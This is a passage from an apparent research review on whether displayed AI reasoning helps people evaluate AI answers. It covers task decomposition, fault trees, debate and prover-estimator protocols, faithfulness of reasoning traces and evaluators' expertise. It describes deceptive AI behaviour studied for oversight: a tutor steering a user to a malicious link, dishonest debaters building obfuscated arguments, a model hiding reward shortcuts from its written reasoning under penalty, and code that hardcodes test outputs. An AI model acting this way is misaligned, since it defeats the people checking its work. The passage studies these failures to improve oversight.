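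That explanation conflicts with the researchers' description of the display. According to the methods section and appendix, people saw the AI's answer to every subtask, so they weren't shielded from its views. A green badge marked the answers it was confident about, and orange marked the ones where it needed help. A simpler explanation is that delegation didn't help overall. A method that gives people no useful help won't make them more accurate when the AI is right, so it can't produce the asymmetry that signals overreliance.

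### Where delegation helped and where it failed

The overall result combines very different kinds of questions. The table counts a question as answered correctly if most of the responses to it were correct. The last column also includes some pilot questions.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Delegation | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 49% |
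| Reading long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 5% |

There are so few questions that two of them change the result by 10 points in the first row and 18 in the third. The results are therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for proving them.

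The search questions come closest to what supporters of decomposition have in mind. In a typical one, people had to identify a politician from several separate facts, each of which they could look up without knowing the others. The AI sent people nearly half of the subtasks. On these questions, delegation produced more correct answers than either people or the AI alone, but only two more than people alone.

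The larger gain, 25 points on long stories, probably has little to do with people judging parts. The AI answered nearly all the subtasks itself and then combined the answers, and the result was exactly as accurate as the AI working alone.

With delegation, the number of correct answers on graduate-level science questions fell from six to one, a drop of 41.7 percentage points. Many of these questions required people to combine several technical constraints at once, such as a molecule's symmetry and the way a chemist would make it. In some cases the AI confidently answered every subtask itself and still reached a wrong conclusion. Part of the drop may also come from a flaw in the test, which always listed the correct choice first. People picked the first option 38% of the time on these questions, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions. That habit could help people answering alone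 but not people answering subtasks.

The most striking result came from the deception task, where people had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Guessing yes or no would get about half of these right. The researchers summarize the result as a change of zero points, but their appendix shows that the number of correct answers fell from nine to zero.

The subtasks show what went wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split the job of judging this conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. Nobody was asked whether the tutor had a hidden goal, so people could have answered every subtask correctly without getting closer to answering the original question.

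### A larger study with a different result

In a much larger test, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. They didn't limit the test to questions on which the AI was unsure. One form of help gave people up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. The other was a new version of subtask delegation using Gemini, in which people could edit the AI's subanswers.

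This time delegation did show the pattern of overreliance. When Gemini was wrong, the majority of three people working alone was right 36.2% of the time. With delegated subtasks, this fell to 21.8%. When Gemini was right, accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Candidate answers had a similar effect. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when Claude was wrong and rose by 7.3 points when it was right.

Overall accuracy almost completely hides this, since it rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with delegation. But if people are there to correct the AI, how often they are right when it is wrong matters more. Of 1,000 questions Gemini got wrong, people would correct about 362 alone and 218 with delegated subtasks.

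In practice, people had few parts left to answer, so they were mostly reading the AI's conclusions in pieces. On the largest set of questions, which covered cultural knowledge, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it had left none blank.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, three people working alone chose between two replies to someone worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. All three picked reply A, as the original user had. Another three people saw the AI's answers to subquestions, including which reply was more empathetic and detailed in validating the user's concern (B) and which was better overall (also B). All three picked B. The last subquestion repeats the original question, so splitting up the task had not hidden the AI's verdict.

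The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also scored the AI as right or wrong based on an answer it gave separately, which didn't always match the advice people saw. Even so, the drop was large with both kinds of help, and the study is far bigger than the one that found no asymmetry.

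### Isolation and hidden verdicts

None of these experiments shows that isolating steps protects people from persuasion. Ought isolated the steps but had no group that read whole arguments. The two later studies compared delegation with working alone, but they let people see the AI's subanswers and sometimes its overall view.

Isolation could still help because a judge who doesn't know the conclusion can't be swayed by it. But designers could hide the conclusion without hiding the context. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people tended to rely too much on an AI when they saw its verdict along with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Shi and colleagues report that people in the same experiment relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. A judge who sees that evidence can still notice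 that a quote is misleading, which Ought's judges often could not.

Hiding the AI's final answer can make people less accurate when the AI is right. One question in the larger study asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini answered correctly, but people saw only its subquestions and some of its subanswers. Three people each started from a different fact that the AI had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director.

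Isolating the steps also can't help if the steps are hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about AI safety research, where one step might be to decide how much an experiment bears on whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the main question. Ought's judges disagreed widely even about whether a few quotes from a film review supported a simple claim.

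The case for judging parts in isolation is therefore strongest when a question is made up of facts that people can look up separately, and even then the evidence is only a few extra correct answers out of 20. When the meaning of a step depends on the rest of the argument, judges need to see the rest, even if that exposes them to its persuasive parts.

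## Errors that no displayed step reveals

Someone who reads a whole argument has more context than someone who judges steps in isolation, but can still find only the errors that appear in it. The case for decomposition depends on a wrong answer having at least one visible bad step, so being good at checking steps won't help if they all look fine.

The earlier arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Take a reader of six-step solutions who catches 70% of bad steps (d) and wrongly flags 5% of good ones (f). Let u be the share of wrong answers with no bad step on display. The reader will treat those answers just like right ones, so the share of wrong answers they accept becomes:

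F = (1 − u)(1 − d)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ + u(1 − f)ⁿ

When every wrong answer has a visible bad step (u = 0), the reader accepts 23% of wrong answers (F), as before. F rises to 33% if a fifth of wrong answers have no visible bad step, and to 48% if half have none. H, the share of right answers accepted, stays at 74%. When u is 20%, even a reader who caught every visible bad step would accept 15% of wrong answers. These values of u are invented, but there are several ways a wrong answer can lack a visible bad step.

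### What people forget when a diagram leaves it out

The simplest way for a display to hide an error is to leave something out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published in 1978 on fault trees, which are diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems".

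Some college students saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the six named branches removed. All estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch. Those who saw a shortened tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The instructions warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The table compares what people assigned to "other" with what they should have assigned, based on the answers of similar people who saw the full tree. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how much of the missing branches' share people moved to "other".

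| Who judged | Branches removed | Assigned to "other" | Should have been | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. For example, when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were left out, students attributed 43% of failures to the battery, up from 26%.

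Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That description seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. The groups of mechanics were small, though. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches but still didn't allow enough for them.

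People may have had reasons other than forgetting. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: missing causes don't come to mind, the branches are ambiguous, and people find the tree credible. If the branches are ambiguous, someone might count a faulty starter as a battery problem rather than overlook it, so the table would exaggerate how much people missed.

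In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This may be the more worrying result for evaluators. If an AI lists only half the risks of an operation, a patient might underestimate the total risk as well as misjudge which risks matter.

Ought's judges made a similar mistake, though they were judging an argument rather than a diagram of causes. They accepted a claim about a banned film without noticing that its subclaims didn't support it. An omission can also occur before anyone starts judging. When an AI divided the task of detecting a deceptive gardening tutor into smaller questions, it included none about the tutor's motives.

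### A flaw that nobody can locate

An error can also go unnoticed in an argument that shows every step, if there are so many steps that nobody can find the bad one. Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran into this problem in *Debate update* while testing debate, a proposed method for supervising AI. In a debate, two AIs defend different answers to a question and gradually narrow their disagreement to a claim that a human judge can settle. Barnes and Christiano used people as the debaters and gave them physics questions.

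Researchers studying debate found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, including ambiguity and evasion. But a dishonest debater could still build what they call an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step fails.

One of their examples involves a very large number, and a slightly expanded version shows the problem more clearly. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two different primes. A mathematical test can quickly show that the number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues as follows:

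- If the number isn't prime, it has a divisor between 2 and its square root.
- Split that interval into 1,000 ranges.
- There is no divisor in range 1, none in range 2, and so on up to range 1,000.
- Therefore the number is prime.

The logic is valid, and 999 of the 1,000 claims about ranges are true. The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but can't identify it without knowing roughly where the divisor is, and that may be far too hard to work out. A judge who picks ten ranges at random has a 1% chance of including the false one, and might not recognize it even then.

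Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular argument would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that finding divisors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so failing to find the mistake is weak evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

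In their recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the first seven is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

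The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can look the same. In Barnes and Christiano's honest comparison arguments, the debaters had written about 30 claims before finishing half the tree. The largest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely. That small difference matters because if 30 independent claims must all be true, the conclusion is 74% likely when each claim is 99% likely, but 29% likely when each is 96% likely. Few people could tell by reading a claim whether it is 99% or 96% likely.

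Someone checking a six-step math solution can look at every step, so this problem matters little there. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is short enough for us to find even a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. A reasoning trace with hundreds of steps may not meet either condition.

### A debate that doesn't require finding the flaw

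The main proposed remedy is to change who has to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. Another AI, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. The prover must then challenge one estimate as too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can answer.

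Suppose the dishonest prover splits the possible divisors of the large number into two ranges, each equally likely to contain the divisor, and claims of each range that it contains none. The estimator gives each claim a 50% chance of being true. One of these estimates is too low, since one range really has no divisor, but the prover doesn't know which and will be wrong half the time if it guesses. The estimator can therefore defend its doubts without finding the false claim.

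Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator in this protocol can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. They also prove that an honest prover can always win, but only if it can break its claim into subclaims that it can solve and the breakdown is stable. A breakdown is stable, roughly, if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion.

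The 30-claim argument isn't stable, because lowering each claim's probability from 99% to 96% cuts the chance that the conclusion is right from 74% to 29%. The same change would barely affect an argument that needs only 20 of its 30 claims to be true. In programming, a prover might make its case similarly robust by supplying many tests, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

The protocol protects against accepting wrong answers, but it also rejects true claims that have no stable breakdown. That may be a good tradeoff in safety work, but we don't know how many useful arguments are stable. Stability has also been hard to define. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects by defining stability differently.

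The proofs assume that people judge the final, small questions correctly. Ought's judges often disagreed about small questions, so this assumption may be hard to satisfy. The protocol also needs a second AI, which someone reading an ordinary chatbot answer doesn't have. But that reader can ask whether the answer would hold if the reasoning contained one or two mistakes.

### Can people tell which steps mattered?

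Displayed reasoning can also mislead people about what produced the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree tried to identify which sentences in an AI's reasoning had influenced later ones.

The researchers took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 grade-school math problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later target sentence. If the target's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it.

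Each person answered 50 questions. Each question showed the math problem, the reasoning up to the target, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. It also included a hint showing how the target would begin without that sentence.

People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half the people chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

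Scores varied widely by model, which the average does not show. People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, well above chance, but 21% on Qwen-3's, below chance. Levy and colleagues call the failure universal, which fits the Qwen-3 results better than the DeepSeek-R1 results. The study used so few problems that the choice of questions may also have contributed to the gap.

One of their examples shows why a low score doesn't necessarily mean that people misunderstood the argument. In the problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model would have started to write about what to find first. Another option looks like the obvious source of the target sentence because it restates the problem, including the length of each sprint.

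The restatement made no difference because the model could still get the length from the original problem. Someone who chose the restatement would be wrong about what influenced the model but right about what supports the claim. An evaluator checking whether the answer is correct mostly needs to know what supports it. The models also solved every problem in the study correctly, so the results can't show whether people who misjudge what influenced the model accept more wrong answers.

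### Two sentences that look equally important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure influence on the final answer instead of on the next sentence. They restart the model from just before a step and from just after it, 50 times each, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. The importance of the step is the difference:

importance = P(same answer | reasoning including the step) − P(same answer | reasoning before the step)

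In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning includes two remarks about a possible error, and they look almost equally important on the page. The first is about the problem setup, and the model's chance of reaching its final answer doesn't change. The second is about the coordinates of point A. The model then finds a sign error, and its chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

This study used language models as judges, so it doesn't directly show what people would notice. The models had to find the steps that changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in the main tests did this. Models without special training did poorly. Du and colleagues then trained some models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each trained model ranked as most important.

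On problems like those in training, 55–60% of these top-ranked steps were truly important when the answer was wrong, but only 8–16% were when it was right. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge would have scored only about 62% when the answer was wrong and 72% when it was right.

The important steps were easier to find in wrong answers, which is encouraging for evaluators. But Du and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect a pattern that is easy to spot. When the small model that wrote the reasoning went wrong, the important step was often the last line, where it gave an answer that the earlier steps hadn't been leading to. A person could catch that by checking whether the last line follows from the rest. Larger models may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

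A step can also be necessary to an argument without being important in this sense. If a model would almost always calculate the discount on the jacket correctly, writing down "$20" barely changes its chance of reaching the right answer. But if the model wrote "$25" and used that figure in later steps, the answer would be wrong. A tool that showed evaluators only the influential steps could therefore hide steps they need to check.

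The same measure can detect reasoning that makes almost no difference to the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and sometimes added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the suggested answer 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it, while the share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%. With the cue, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began.

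### Training a model to keep quiet about shortcuts

Training could make this kind of mismatch worse. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut for earning a high score without doing the task properly. The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

Someone who read only the reasoning would see fewer shortcuts in both cases and might conclude that the model was behaving better. A lack of suspicious remarks would therefore be weaker evidence of good behavior after such training, even if the reasoning was just as easy to read.

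### Judging the answer and understanding the model

An evaluator may misjudge an answer because the reasoning omits an important consideration or contains a flaw that nobody can locate. If an AI recommends surgery but leaves out a serious risk, the recommendation may be wrong even though every displayed reason is true. A long argument with one bad step that nobody can find may also reach a wrong conclusion. Knowing how the model works wouldn't necessarily solve either problem, since the model may not have factored in the risk or identified the flaw.

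Sometimes it doesn't matter if the displayed reasoning misrepresents how an AI reached its answer. Suppose an AI memorized in training that the customer with the $80 jacket gets $34 in change, then writes a calculation that played no part in producing that answer. An evaluator who checks the discount, the tax and the subtraction can still accept $34, because the calculation proves the answer wherever it came from.

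The cause of an AI's answer matters more when the displayed steps don't prove the answer. Someone who asks an AI whether to accept a job may get four true reasons to say yes. Even after verifying each one, they have to trust that the AI weighed them fairly. If the AI said yes because the user sounded keen, that trust is misplaced, and the displayed reasons may give no sign of this influence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found this when a user suggested a wrong answer. An evaluator could ask again without sounding keen and see whether the answer changes.

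How the AI got its answer also matters to anyone deciding whether to use it again. An AI that remembered the answer $34 instead of calculating it might fail when the jacket costs $90, so a correct proof on one problem is weak evidence that it will solve the next. Testing it on new problems would reveal that weakness even if its displayed reasoning didn't.

Hidden shortcuts can matter both for judging an answer and for judging the model that produced it. Suppose a model writes a program that passes a test only because it has copied the expected outputs into the code. An evaluator can discover that the program is wrong by running it on other inputs, regardless of the displayed reasoning. But someone who wants to know whether the model tends to cheat needs to learn that it copied the outputs on purpose, and a failed test alone can't distinguish that from an honest mistake.

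## Whether expert evaluators benefit more

Experts have the best chance of noticing what an AI's reasoning leaves out, because they know what ought to be there. They should also find the visible steps easier to check. An accountant would probably notice that the AI had taxed the jacket's original price. But the accountant could work out the $34 faster than they could read the AI's reasoning, so they might not need it. Experts may also be as easy to persuade as anyone else if the reasoning uses the language of their profession.

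The kind of expertise matters. A radiologist knows a lot about chest X-rays but may be unable to diagnose the one on the screen. A patient may recognize their own rare disease without knowing much medicine. Someone who uses chatbots every day may know how they tend to fail but know nothing about X-rays.

### Better checking doesn't guarantee a bigger gain

An invented example shows why "who benefits more?" can have two answers. Suppose an AI gives six-step answers and half of them are right. A novice who sees only the answer has to guess, while an expert can partly work it out. When they see the steps, the novice catches 50% of bad steps and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The expert catches 90% and wrongly flags 2%. The earlier formulas for step-by-step checking then give:

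| Evaluator | Display | H | F | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Answer alone | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Novice | With steps | 53% | 30% | 0.62 | 62% |
| Expert | Answer alone | 85% | 20% | 1.88 | 82.5% |
| Expert | With steps | 89% | 9% | 2.54 | 90% |

A study could truthfully report either the expert or the novice as benefiting more, depending on the measure it uses. The expert is much better at checking, but the steps improve both people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') by about the same amount. The novice gains more accuracy, 12 points to the expert's 7, because the expert had less room to improve. But the expert avoids a larger share of the wrong answers they would have accepted without the steps (F).

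### People who said they knew the answer

Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each exam problem before showing them the AI's answer. The table shows how accurately they judged the answers. The number of judgments, in brackets, is calculated from the published percentages.

| Familiarity | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
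| Knew the answer | 80.0% (35) | 63.6% (11) | 79.2% (24) | 61.5% (13) |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% (97) | 61.7% (94) | 51.8% (83) | 64.0% (89) |
| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% (60) | 58.9% (95) | 57.0% (93) | 56.7% (90) |

The first row provides almost no evidence that a full trace harms people who already know the answer. The 63.6% comes from just 11 judgments, seven of them correct, and the 16-point gap between the trace and the bare answer has a standard error of about 16 points.

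People's claims to know the answer weren't very reliable either. Those who made this claim and saw only the AI's answer accepted all 17 right answers, but also 7 of the 18 wrong ones. Unlike the other participants, anyone who claimed to know the answer also had to choose one before seeing the AI's. Committing to an answer might have affected how they judged the AI's, whatever they knew.

People claimed to know the answer 35 times in the answer-only group and 11 times in the trace group, even though they made the claim before seeing the display. A few confident people in one group could explain this difference. Reading long traces on earlier problems may also have made people less willing to say they knew the next answer.

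The other two rows are more informative. Among people who couldn't solve the problem, the trace raised accuracy by 12 points, with a standard error of about 8. They accepted more right answers (70% with the trace, 55% without) and fewer wrong ones (51% with, 61% without). Among people who thought they might solve it with more time, the trace raised accuracy by 14 points, with a standard error of about 7. They accepted 79% of right answers with the trace and 50% without, and 55% of wrong answers in both cases.

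This fits the prediction that seeing the AI's reasoning helps people who can follow a solution but would struggle to produce one. We can't learn much about experts from the study, since all the participants were high school graduates.

### Physicians and earlier AI

The best evidence on professional expertise predates today's chatbots. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each diagnosed eight patients using written advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

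| Measure | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 50% | 62% |
| Right diagnoses when the advice was right | 90% | 75% |

The last two rows are approximations calculated from the reported figures. They suggest that radiologists were better at telling right advice from wrong, because they did better with both kinds. If they had only been more suspicious, they would also have rejected more of the right advice. If we treat every wrong diagnosis as accepting the wrong advice, the radiologists' d' is about 1.3, compared with about 0.4 for the other physicians.

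Despite their expertise, radiologists were wrong about half the time when the advice was wrong. They rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Experts who say they distrust AI may therefore still follow its advice.

Experience similarly gave radiologists partial protection against wrong AI suggestions in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

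Neither study compared advice with and without reasoning. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 222 physicians received advice with or without an explanation, in the form of marks on the X-ray showing where to look. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among non-radiologists, which was statistically significant, and by 3.4 points among radiologists, which was not.

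The title suggests that non-experts benefit and experts don't, but the two groups' gains differ by only 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. All the advice was also correct, so accuracy would have risen whether the marks helped physicians check the advice or just made them more likely to follow it.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad AI advice. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible for cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the AI had used.

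| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are relative to the clinicians' 73% accuracy without AI. Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point increase in harm to a 7-point reduction. The explanations may have helped a little, but they are unlikely to have canceled the 11-point loss. There is also no sign that they made the clinicians more gullible.

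Other studies of specialists have also found small benefits from adding explanations to an AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

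In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a study of 76 dermatologists, explanations raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas that people identify and the share of harmless lesions they clear. Dermatologists couldn't have raised it just by diagnosing melanoma more often, but they could have raised it by copying a good AI more often. The effect also varied a lot between dermatologists, with 34 doing better with explanations and 20 doing worse.

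### Physicians and language models

Explanations from a language model are more like the reasoning a chatbot displays. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study that compared how these explanations affected primary care physicians and people without medical training. Both groups diagnosed skin lesions from images. They saw the AI's prediction alone, with a written explanation, or with pictures of similar lesions.

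The explanations made the untrained people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4% with an explanation, more than with either of the other displays. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% with the prediction alone. The explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

Physicians were harder to persuade. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. These figures don't separate right advice from wrong advice, so they can't show whether physicians got better at telling the two apart or just rejected more advice overall.

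But explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, so they had a better idea of which diagnoses to doubt. That could help in a clinic, where an unsure doctor can order another test or ask a colleague. People who solved law-school problems with an AI didn't get this benefit from seeing its reasoning. A physician who knows what a melanoma looks like can compare the explanation with the image, while someone without training may have only the explanation to rely on.

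More specialized knowledge doesn't clearly add to the benefit. Spitzer and colleagues separately analyzed radiologists diagnosing cases in their own subspecialty. Compared with working alone, these specialists were 13 points more accurate with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and 8 points more accurate with its standard output. This 5-point difference was smaller than the 7-point difference in the full sample. Many radiologists reported several specialties and could appear in both comparisons. As noted earlier, part of the benefit may have come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

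The same experiment offers some evidence that professional-sounding reasoning can mislead professionals. One group of radiologists saw a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible conditions with a short reason for each, which is how physicians often think through a case. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, they followed it 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw the standard output did so 25% and 31% of the time.

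That is a large difference, but GPT-4's first choice was also wrong more often in the list format, in seven of the 20 cases compared with five for the standard output. Radiologists might have misdiagnosed some of those extra cases anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions can look complete and keep physicians from thinking of others, much as the shortened fault trees did with car mechanics.

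*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that radiology residents with more training were much less likely to be misled by a language model's wrong estimates of breast cancer risk (odds ratio 0.09 for training level). But the study had only 20 residents, and they read written descriptions of scans instead of the scans. It also tested the effect of showing risk estimates, not reasoning.

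Cardiologists did well in a more realistic trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of the model's responses. Assessments by cardiologists working with the model contained fewer errors overall, and the paper concludes that cardiologists usually catch the hallucinations. Many were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. The cardiologists could also question the model, which corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination. People reading a fixed explanation can't question it, though knowing what to ask also takes expertise.

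### Experienced screeners of new ideas

Many professional judgments lack the kind of right answer that an expert can often recognize in medicine. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on one such judgment. The researchers had 72 experts and 156 community members screen 48 entries in a global health competition for MIT Solve, an organization that funds social ventures, and decide which should go forward.

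The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working alone, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and seeing that recommendation with reasons.

AI help, and seeing the AI's reasons, had about the same effects on experts and community members. People with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Seeing the AI's reasons made no significant difference when it recommended rejection on factual grounds, but people followed its recommendations to reject on subjective grounds 12 percentage points more often if they saw the reasons.

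We would expect this if reasons persuade people mainly when they are hard to check. An expert can look up whether an application meets a factual requirement, but not whether an idea is promising enough.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later version of the paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, examined whether people's decisions improved. People screened entries better with AI recommendations than alone, but adding reasons made them follow the AI more without further improving their decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright's (2026) report on the newest version, describes a substantial increase in rejections of entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

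This is the strongest evidence here that reasons can sway experienced people without informing them. But the study counted screeners as experts if they were employees, sponsors or reviewers for MIT Solve. They probably understood the competition better than the community members, but they didn't necessarily know more about a particular medical device or health program. The study therefore can't show that specialists in those subjects would be equally easy to persuade.

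The mouse-tracking data are more encouraging. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for rejecting an entry overrode the AI more often, especially when they saw its written reasons. But the clicks may not have caused the overrides, because screeners who already doubted a recommendation had more reason to look into it.

Explanations may also make expertise less useful by drawing attention away from what people are supposed to judge. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's advice on a shift plan. When the advice came with explanations, people spent more of their attention on the explanation and less on the plan. Their acceptance of the advice and their confidence didn't change significantly, although several said that explanations made them more willing to act on it.

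### Does knowing about AI help?

The trial of physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course shows that training people to use AI doesn't ensure they will question its reasoning. A newsletter by Patel reports average scores of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with sound advice. The flawed advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases, according to the newsletter. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

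If the errors affected only those three cases, they would have lowered scores there by about 23 points, twice the overall difference. But all the physicians had taken the course, so we don't know whether it prevented an even larger drop. The trial also compared flawed advice with sound advice, not reasoning with bare answers, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without seeing any reasoning.

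People's own ratings of their AI knowledge aren't much help either. In the 2023 X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues found that physicians who rated their AI knowledge higher made more accurate diagnoses. But all the advice was right, so these physicians may have been better at judging it or more willing to accept it. Radiologists also rated their AI knowledge higher than the other physicians did, though the analysis accounted for specialty.

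### Discrimination or just more rejection?

Some of these experiments compare people with different levels of expertise and also vary what they see. But none reports H and F for both experts and non-experts, with and without reasoning, and we need those figures to compare the gains in discrimination. The X-ray experiment with marks comes close, but its advice was never wrong. In the skin-lesion experiment, reasoning increased overreliance among untrained people, but the results don't include the same breakdown for physicians. In the screening experiment, experts and non-experts responded similarly, but people disagreed about what counted as a right answer.

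The evidence that experts are generally better at telling good AI advice from bad is much stronger than the evidence that they benefit more from seeing its reasoning. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists made better use of correct advice than non-radiologists did and were less likely to be misled by incorrect advice. They had this advantage without seeing a chain of thought, so we can't assume that displayed reasoning causes it.

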